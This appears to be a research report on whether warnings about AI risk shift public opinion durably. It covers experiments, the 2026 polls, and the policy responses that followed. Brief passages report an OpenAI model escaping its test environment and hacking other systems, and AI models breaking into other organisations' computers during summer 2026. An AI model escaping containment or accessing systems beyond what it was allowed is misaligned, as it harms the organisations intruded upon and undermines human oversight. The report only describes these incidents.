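*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. Each headline came with a few lines of text. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

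The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales, the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. That is close to the effect of a climate article on sceptics' sense of urgency (0.23) and less than half the effect of the newspaper op-eds (0.52).

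Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but their likelihood 0.36 points higher. Neither difference appeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is about individuals, and that extinction warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

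Informal polls by the research group AI Impacts show how easily a reply can cancel a warning. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points; 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

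In an earlier round, AI Impacts presented each argument with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 times. Only 40 people were in that round, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign the counterarguments. Still, news stories about AI risk often quote a sceptic, and a short reply may be enough to remove the initial effect, so that there is no change in belief left to fade.

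One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Two of the real arguments raised people's estimates less than the dummy did. One of these was that many experts are worried. A reader of the results suggested that the 5% chance of extinction mentioned in that argument may have pulled down the estimates of people who had started higher.

### Policy views, experts and officials

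Warnings that AI will soon take people's jobs seem to have little effect on which policies people support. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave most of their 2,440 American participants a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. According to a UC Merced press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), support for retraining, a basic income and other measures hardly changed. Only the 2060 date clearly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Emphasising how close the danger is may therefore damage campaigners' credibility more than it adds urgency.

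Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, gave people in the United States and Japan figures on how many jobs AI could replace, and people in both countries revised their beliefs. New facts about AI and jobs, like facts about inequality, can change what people expect without changing what they want the government to do.

Reassurance can change policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental impact with 2,142 Americans, and the positive messages lowered support for regulation. In an older experiment by Brewer and Wilson, people who read about AI as a form of social progress supported AI more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the warning and how much from the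 praise.

Campaigners have reason to target experts and officials, who are few and influential. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field gave AI experts one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked some local officials to think about AI's long-term effects before answering, which made no statistically significant difference.

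### Which warnings people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which themes would lead people to act. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and recruited 1,063 Americans, who each saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest. Extinction ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages, so it can't show whether even the top-ranked one would change anyone's mind. People are also poor judges of what persuades them. Participants in the AI Impacts polls rated the dummy argument about music as the third most compelling of the eleven, and neither climate sceptics nor climate advocates could predict which of the 60 climate articles would work best. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because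 they thought it was up to them to retrain. A popular theme may therefore do little to increase pressure for a law.

Campaigners may be able to warn about present and future dangers together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which a single sequence of messages worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The sequence began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with catastrophes that might follow. Because people in a dial test react while they listen, the results indicate what holds their attention but not what they remember.

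### Has anyone asked the same people again?

Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey could not track changes over time, and Field lists the same limitation. Hoes and Gilardi barred people who had taken part in one of their experiments from the later ones, which kept the samples separate but meant that nobody answered twice.

Hoes and Gilardi would have learned little from a follow-up to their largest experiment anyway. If its four groups were equal, each had 1,200 people. If 70% of participants had come back, Hoes and Gilardi would have had a good chance of detecting a remaining effect only if it was at least about 0.14 standard deviations, which is about two thirds of the original effect.

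Some studies have followed people's opinions of AI over time without testing a warning about its dangers. In a US panel survey, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI later changed. But people chose their own news, so something else about them may explain the change. In a field experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, researchers varied whether an algorithm or a human employer hired them and surveyed their attitudes three times. That study was about letting AI make decisions such as hiring, which is a different concern from losing control of AI.

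The closest substitute for direct evidence may be an experiment by Baum and colleagues, which used videos about breaking up large technology companies. Less than half of the videos' effects remained after a week, though opinions about market power are at best a rough guide to beliefs about extinction from AI.

### Should beliefs about AI fade faster or slower?

Beliefs about AI might fade quickly because many people know little about the subject. Someone asked for the probability of human extinction may have to make up a number, and in the AI Impacts polls people gave much lower numbers when they answered by pressing buttons. A person who makes up one number before reading an article and a higher one afterwards may go back to the first a month later, as the Italians seem to have done with homes at risk from disasters. There is also a lot of similar AI news, so if Graeber and colleagues are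 right about interference, readers should easily confuse one story about a dangerous model with another. People who use AI every day also mostly see it work without harming anyone.

Changed beliefs about AI may fade more slowly than those about climate change, because many readers have a settled opinion about climate change to return to but none about AI. New incidents also keep AI in the news, which should remind readers of earlier warnings.

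The control group also sees frequent news about AI, so the retention ratio could fall even while people who read a warning grow more worried. Those readers would then have learned early what everyone else learned later, which could still matter if a vote took place in between.

How quickly changed beliefs fade probably depends on which beliefs researchers measure. Changes in people's estimates of the probability of extinction should fade fast, because few people have any way to work out that probability. The idea that AI is one of the things that could cause extinction is easier to remember and should last longer. Until someone measures either, the average of 44% after about ten days in Coppock's experiments is a reasonable guess.

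### The missing experiment

A panel experiment that could test the fading and accumulation views on AI would need four groups, with people assigned at random.

| Group | Start | Day 10 | Day 30 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated article | Unrelated article | Unrelated article | Baseline for the other groups |
| One warning | Warning | Unrelated article | Unrelated article | How fast the effect fades |
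| Three warnings | Warning | New warning | New warning | Whether effects add up |
| Warning and reply | Warning | Sceptical reply | Unrelated article | Whether opposition speeds up fading |

Everyone would answer questions a week before the first article, right after it, and again after 10, 30, 90 and 180 days, always before reading anything new that day. Surveying people a week earlier avoids asking the same questions twice in one sitting, as the Observatory did. The 180-day survey is the most important because a lasting effect and a slowly fading one can look the same after a month.

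Each survey should begin with questions that don't mention AI, such as what the country's most important problem is and what is most likely to cause human extinction. Researchers can then ask how worried people are, how probable they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a particular law, and then offer them a choice that requires a sacrifice, such as giving up part of a bonus payment. Researchers should draw each warning from a set of several articles, so that the result doesn't depend on one text. They should also recruit people over several months. If everyone started at once, a major AI incident would reach them all at the same point in the experiment, and researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effect of time passing.

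The number of people needed depends mostly on how strong the warnings are. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs

n = 15.7 / d²

which gives about 700 people when d is 0.15, the figure that Haaland and colleagues recommend. Adjusting for people's answers from a week before the first article reduces this number. If those answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, researchers can multiply n by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.

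Suppose the initial effect is 0.2 standard deviations, roughly what Hoes and Gilardi found, and a quarter of it remains after six months. Then d is 0.05 and n is 6,280 people per group, which the adjustment reduces to about 4,020. If 60% of people return for the last survey, each group must start with 6,700 people, and the whole experiment needs about 27,000. The table repeats the calculation for stronger warnings.

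| Initial effect (standard deviations) | People needed if half remains | People needed if a quarter remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 4,300 |

These sample sizes would also be enough to detect whether three warnings have twice the lasting effect of one. Detecting a smaller benefit from repetition would take more people.

The cheapest improvement is therefore to test many articles in a short pilot study and use the most persuasive. The initial effect would be larger than a typical article's, but this would not necessarily distort the retention ratio, since Coppock found that strong messages kept about the same share of their effect as weak ones. A campaign group that only wanted to know how fast a warning's effect fades could drop the three-warnings and reply groups. With articles as persuasive as the newspaper op-eds, it would need a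 little over 2,000 people, about four times as many as the Observatory recruited for its first study.

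## Public concern about AI before and after the warnings of September 2026

No researchers have warned people about AI's dangers in an experiment and then questioned them again weeks later, but pollsters have asked the public the same questions for years. Several people in the AI industry issued alarming warnings in September 2026, so polls from before and after that month offer a natural test. The test is rough because there was no control group, but some of the questions date back to an earlier round of warnings in 2023.

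### The warnings

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned. *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* (Queally, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the big AI companies care too much about winning a race and too little about keeping "superhuman systems" under control. Coxon said people in the industry fear that such systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other laboratory staff publicly estimated the risk, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also made statements.

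After such a burst, public concern might peak and then fall back within months, as the fading view predicts. It might instead rise to a new level and stay there, which would fit the accumulation view. Or it might already have been rising for other reasons, in which case the warnings only coincided with part of a longer rise. To tell these apart, a pollster needs to ask the same question at least twice before the warnings, once soon after them and again some months later.

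Most of the polls that made news in September 2026 measured opinion only once. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll, and the "now" in its title suggests a change that a single poll can't show. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people of their own accord. Eleven months earlier, in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll covered by Android Central, most Americans already thought that AI would one day destroy humanity.

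### After the warnings of 2023

In late March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of May. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 Americans on 3 April, found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov has repeated the question since.

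| Field dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 2024 | – | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |
| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

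Concern fell by 10 points in 20 months, far more than sampling error could explain. This looks like a peak followed by a slow decline. If 36% was the level without any special alarm, 7 of the 10 extra points remained in November 2023, more than seven months after the first poll. The retention ratio would then be 0.7, whereas the newspaper op-eds kept only half of their effect after a month.

The comparison is biased in favor of the warnings, though. The series starts after the letter, so nobody knows how many points the letter added. ChatGPT was also only a few months old in April 2023, and some of the alarm may have worn off as people got used to it. Any short jump caused by the extinction statement in June would have fallen between two polls.

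Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern in its surveys with Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

YouGov's first poll had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking people how concerned they were, so YouGov checked whether the warning had frightened them into sounding concerned. A second poll of 1,000 people on 7–11 April left the warning until later and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

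Support for the pause may have slipped within days of the letter, while fear of extinction had not changed. In the first poll, 69% of Americans supported the pause. About a week later, 61% of those who got the same question did. The comparison is uncertain because only about a third of the second sample got that version, which makes the margin of error at least 5 points, and because they had just answered questions about the end of humanity.

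British polls from 2023 show that beliefs about the threat from AI changed, but people's first thoughts about AI changed little. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* also reports that 64% wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, and warnings of extinction returned to the front pages. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18% of Britons said that week that their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, essentially the same share as when YouGov had last asked. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

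### A rise that began in 2025

Americans' concern about AI had fully recovered from its earlier decline by April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned. YouGov (2025) reports a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports 45% in spring 2026. More people answered "not sure" in 2026 than in 2023. Among the rest, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

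However, concern had fallen among younger adults and risen among older ones. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. The margins of error for these small groups are at least 6 points, but the changes are much larger than that.

Answers to other repeated questions also changed before September. In the table, the YouGov rows give the share of respondents who expected AI to have negative effects on society. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its September sequel asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI.

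| Question | Field dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: negative for society | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 34% |
| | March 2025 | – | 40% |
| | April 2025 | – | 41% |
| | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 47% |
| | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 46% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | April 2025 | – | 44% |
| | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | 55% |
| | September 2026 | – | 53% |
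| Gallup: more harm than good | 2023 | – | 40% |
| | 2025 | – | 31% |
| | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | 39% |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | June 2025 | – | 50% |
| | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% |

Before the warnings, public concern about AI rose by at least 8 points in every poll series except Pew's. Worry about jobs may explain part of the rise. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Support for regulation also grew. In YouGov's polls, the share who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 34% in late 2024 to 48% in April 2026.

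### What changed in September

The Quinnipiac question on daily life is the only one in the table with full national results from before and after 8 September. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the difference has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so a rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The same share had risen 11 points in the year before. A summer of incidents involving rogue AI also fell between the two polls, and apparently did not make people more pessimistic about AI in their own lives either.

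Answers about day-to-day trouble from AI are weak evidence about the fear of extinction that the warnings addressed, because someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting more day-to-day trouble. In September, 73% of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll had not asked this in March, so its results can't show whether this concern had grown. When people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

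YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The warnings may not explain the rise among liberals, because the interviews could have taken place before or after Coxon's resignation. YouGov numbers its articles roughly in order, and this one falls between its polls of 28–31 August and 18–21 September.

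Part of the rise almost certainly came before the warnings. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats were already concerned about AI ending humanity. If liberals were about as concerned as Democrats, about half of the 19-point rise had happened by then. This estimate is rough because liberals and Democrats are different groups, and the figure for Democrats has a margin of error of around 7 points.

YouGov reported rising concern in both the United States and Britain that month. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken ten days after the resignation, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was a response to "a series of warnings" that week. Both reports are consistent with an effect of the warnings, but also with the continuation of a rise that began in 2025.

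### Why different questions don't make a trend

YouGov found 45% of Americans concerned about human extinction from AI in April, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about AI's threat to human survival in September. Differences between the polls probably account for much of the apparent 28-point rise. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov's online respondents could also choose "not sure", and 18% did, while Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone and only about 2% gave no answer.

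The same polls can just as easily be read as showing a fall in concern. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. If that figure is compared with the 73% from September, concern seems to have dropped after the warnings.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five random-sample surveys of Americans from 2026. Each found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the percentages depend heavily on the answer options. Pew offered a middle option, and 37% chose it, while only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered none, and 34% expected more good than harm. Negative answers ranged from Gallup's 39% to Quinnipiac's 55%, although both pollsters interviewed people in the spring. That 16-point gap is larger than any effect one could reasonably expect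 from a few weeks of news.

Even one company's polls can differ like this. In early March 2026, the Economist/YouGov poll let people answer that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 16% expected mainly positive effects (YouGov, 2026). About three weeks later, YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative" instead, and 31% chose a positive answer. YouGov also once asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 37% of Republicans were concerned, compared with 48% when the question was about AI. In another poll that spring, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, though only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

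Roser leaves out YouGov's polls because anyone can sign up to its panel, which can bias the results. This is a good reason to distrust the 45% figure, but it matters less for the trend if the same sort of people join each year.

Publication dates can also be misleading. Pew published an article titled "Democrats are now more worried than Republicans" about AI on 16 September 2026, eight days after the resignation, but it did the interviews in June. Of the five surveys in Roser's main comparison, only the Ipsos survey came after the warnings.

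### Peak, step or longer rise?

The evidence best supports a rise in concern that began before the warnings. The rise appears in the YouGov, Quinnipiac and Gallup figures, and by April 2026 fear of extinction had returned to its 2023 level. The pace varied, with YouGov's numbers climbing quickly in spring 2025 and then more slowly. The September warnings may have added to the rise, but the available figures don't show by how much.

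Between December 2024 and April 2026, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity grew by just over half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 48% by mid-September without any new warnings, or 46% at the slower pace since June 2025. Two polls of 1,100 people can differ by about 5 points by chance, so YouGov's overall September figure would have to be above roughly 52% to be convincing evidence that the warnings had added to concern.

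Telling whether a rise in concern faded or lasted is harder still. Suppose the warnings raised concern by 6 points and half of that was gone by December. A pollster would need to detect a drop of 3 points, or 0.06 standard deviations. By the formula used for the missing AI experiment, that takes about 4,400 people in each poll (15.7/0.06²), before allowing for weighting. YouGov questioned nearly five times that many in April 2023, but most of its polls on AI question only about a quarter of the 4,400 needed.

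Polls from later in the autumn don't show whether concern about AI rose in September and then fell back. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good", but a single poll can't show a trend. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), a daily question from 5 November, is worded similarly to the April poll, but a November figure alone would miss a rise that had already faded.

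The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better starting point because the centre asked random samples of about 1,300 Americans the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The two surveys give a trend from before the warnings, and later rounds with the same questions could be compared with it. Most surveys about AI are done only once, as Our World in Data notes.

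### A split between the parties

Between 2023 and 2026, liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity, but conservatives did not. Opinion may be settling along party lines, as it did on climate change. If so, liberal concern might last through a year with little news about AI risk, because people who share their party's view keep hearing it from politicians and journalists they trust. Further warnings would do little to change conservatives' views.

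The partisan split in concern about AI is recent, but it began before the September warnings. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a survey from October 2025, concluded that AI was not a polarized issue. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. After the warnings, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks were very serious. The two polls asked different questions, so the gaps of 21 and 24 points don't show that the split grew.

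Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are about AI than in whether they are worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. Pew found a 7-point gap between the parties in June. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. Conservatives are also no less afraid of extinction from AI than they were in 2023. We might expect their fear to have fallen if they had come to see the danger as a liberal cause. Independents usually fall between Democrats and Republicans on issues that divide the parties, but in YouGov's April 2026 poll they were the group least concerned about extinction, at 38%.

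The change of president may also explain the gap. A Democrat was in office in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to worry more about a danger when they distrust the government responsible for controlling it. If that is the main cause, the gap should narrow or reverse under the next Democratic president. A gap that lasted through a change of government would be much better evidence that AI had become a party issue.

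## Whether laws need concern that lasts

Politicians may pass a law soon after an alarm and leave it in force long after the public has turned to something else. They may also ignore a belief that lasts for years if few voters would change their vote over it. Both cases can undermine the assumption, made by people who worry about fading beliefs, that politicians lose their reason to act once the public stops being concerned.

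### Believing in a danger and ranking it high

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. So about 2% of voters did both, or 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Among everyone else, 5 to 6% put AI in their top two. Rounding could change these figures by a few points, but convincing more people that extinction is likely might do very little to raise AI's ranking.

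Jain's preferred explanation is that a danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most used.

Politicians have good reason to care how highly voters rank an issue. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In a district with 300,000 voters, that would be 258,000 people. But if 6% put AI in their top two issues, and a tenth of those would switch parties over it, the local representative has only 1,800 votes at stake. An AI company that opposes the standards can lobby against them even if few voters are paying attention. Sociologist Paul Burstein's review of published research,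 *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), found that public opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient.

Eight weeks after the warnings of September 2026, AI was still far from the top of voters' concerns. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the midterm elections named the economy as the most important issue and 3 in 10 named democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, so people may care more about AI when it affects where they live. These polls don't show whether AI's ranking had risen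 since June.

### How fast public discussion fades

The best evidence on how quickly attention falls comes from an experiment with real newspapers and websites. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 33 mostly small American outlets to let them choose when certain articles appeared. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets wrote about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

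About three extra articles raised the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day, but the effect was roughly zero by the sixth. Over the whole period, Americans wrote 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's total. The pattern below follows from these totals if the effect shrank by the same amount each day, roughly as the researchers' main model assumes.

| Day | Extra posts | Increase over a normal day |
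|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,442 | 19% |
| 2 | 3,500 | 16% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 12% |
| 4 | 1,700 | 9% |
| 5 | 800 | 5% |
| 6 | About 0 | 0–2% |

The articles' effect on discussion had fallen by half by the fourth day, whereas newspaper op-eds kept half of their effect on opinion for a month. People seem to stop talking about an issue long before they change their minds back. The articles had 95.7% fewer page views on the sixth day than on the first. Discussion of an article's exact subject lasted longer and was still more than double its normal level on the sixth day. However, the increase was only about 570 posts over the whole period.

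Coverage by larger outlets may have a bigger effect. King and colleagues noticed that posts about water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after a *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water, though they had not randomised that story. Their design could also have missed a small effect that lasted longer than a week, because when the outlets published in the first of the two weeks, any lasting effect would have raised posts in the comparison week too. Twitter posts are also only a rough guide to how voters rank an issue, since people can care about an issue without posting about it.

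### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power shows that a law can outlast the concern that produced it. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a gradual phase-out in 2002. In October 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident five months later, Merkel reversed her position. On 30 June 2011, 111 days after the accident, parliament voted for a faster phase-out by 513 votes to 79.

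By then Germans' concern had already fallen back, but most of them had wanted a phase-out even before the accident. Members of parliament could therefore vote for it without fearing that public opinion would turn against them as soon as news coverage declined.

Opinion turned against Germany's nuclear phase-out too late to stop it. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and six more by the end of 2021. When gas prices rose sharply in 2022, parliament let the last three run for an extra three and a half months. They shut on 15 April 2023, and that month 59% of Germans called the phase-out wrong. By then, the operators had planned their staffing and fuel around closure, and most of the other reactors could no longer be brought back into service.

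The 2002 phase-out was easier to undo because 17 reactors were still running eight years later, so a new majority could extend their lives with a single vote. A law therefore seems more likely to survive a change of opinion if its early effects are hard to reverse. Such a law can also lock in a mistake, as most Germans now think happened. The haste of 2011 also cost the government money. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the law had wrongly denied energy companies compensation for some losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

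### An oil spill that led to no safety law

The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster shows how a policy window can close before a law passes. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil leaked for 87 days. That March, 43% of Americans polled by Gallup had said the country should put the environment before energy production. In May, 55% did. By March 2011 the share was 41%, so none of the rise remained after ten months.

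The House of Representatives narrowly passed a drilling safety bill on 30 July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. An official commission published its recommendations in January 2011, when public opinion was probably close to its old level, and Congress did not pass a safety law based on them. Fading concern was only one reason. The Senate set the bill aside only weeks after the leak stopped, and the Republicans, who were more sympathetic to the oil industry, won the House that November. Still, the commission's proposals would have had a better chance if they had been ready in May 2010.

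The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of March 1989 had a different result. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, so a law can pass more than a year after the accident that prompted it. Members of Congress had been arguing about who should pay for oil spills since the 1970s, so much of the drafting was already done. Spills off California and Texas in 1990 also brought the subject back into the news.

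Thomas Birkland, who studied such events for decades, describes when attention leads to change but doesn't say how often it does. That rate would be hard to calculate because people tend to forget the disasters that changed nothing. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he lists four conditions that help: news coverage, an issue that matters to a large part of the public, organised groups that want change, and existing policy ideas. His earlier comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes illustrates why organised groups matter. Scientists and engineers pressed Congress to reduce earthquake damage, but no similar group did so for hurricanes. This led to less debate about preventing hurricane damage, even though hurricanes struck more often.

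### The accord and the bills of 2026

AI policy in September 2026 met all of Birkland's conditions except priority among voters. News coverage was heavy, and on 16 September more than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards. A detailed proposal already existed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents.

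Congress was also running out of time. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the midterms "essentially shut". Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote. Lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but could not agree on what to do, Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*.

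The White House acted faster, but without binding anyone. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

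| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt a basic set of company standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

No deadline says when the auditors must finish their work.

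The accord came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but that timing does not show that the warnings caused it. Trump had already become more willing to oversee AI. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an order in June restored government access to powerful models before their release. The heads of the leading developers were also calling for regulation and a slowdown, according to Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). A week before the accord, Oliphant's (2026) headline, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, suggested that the president was unmoved by the alarm.

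The wording of the deadlines fits the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers, better than it fits the warnings of extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The warnings may have sped up an agreement that the incidents had already made likely, or the signatories may have hoped to avoid a stricter law.

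Members of Congress also proposed much more after the warnings than before. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes many new ideas in the weeks before 9 October. By 4 December there were three main bills, none of them law, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

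| Bill | Main difference | Who would test models | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Independent organisations | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Government staff inside the companies | Two Democrats, one Republican |

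The proposals had become stronger since July. The first version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules, but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act had also lost its Republican co-leader, at least formally. The Democrats' midterm victory could explain both changes just as well as the warnings do.

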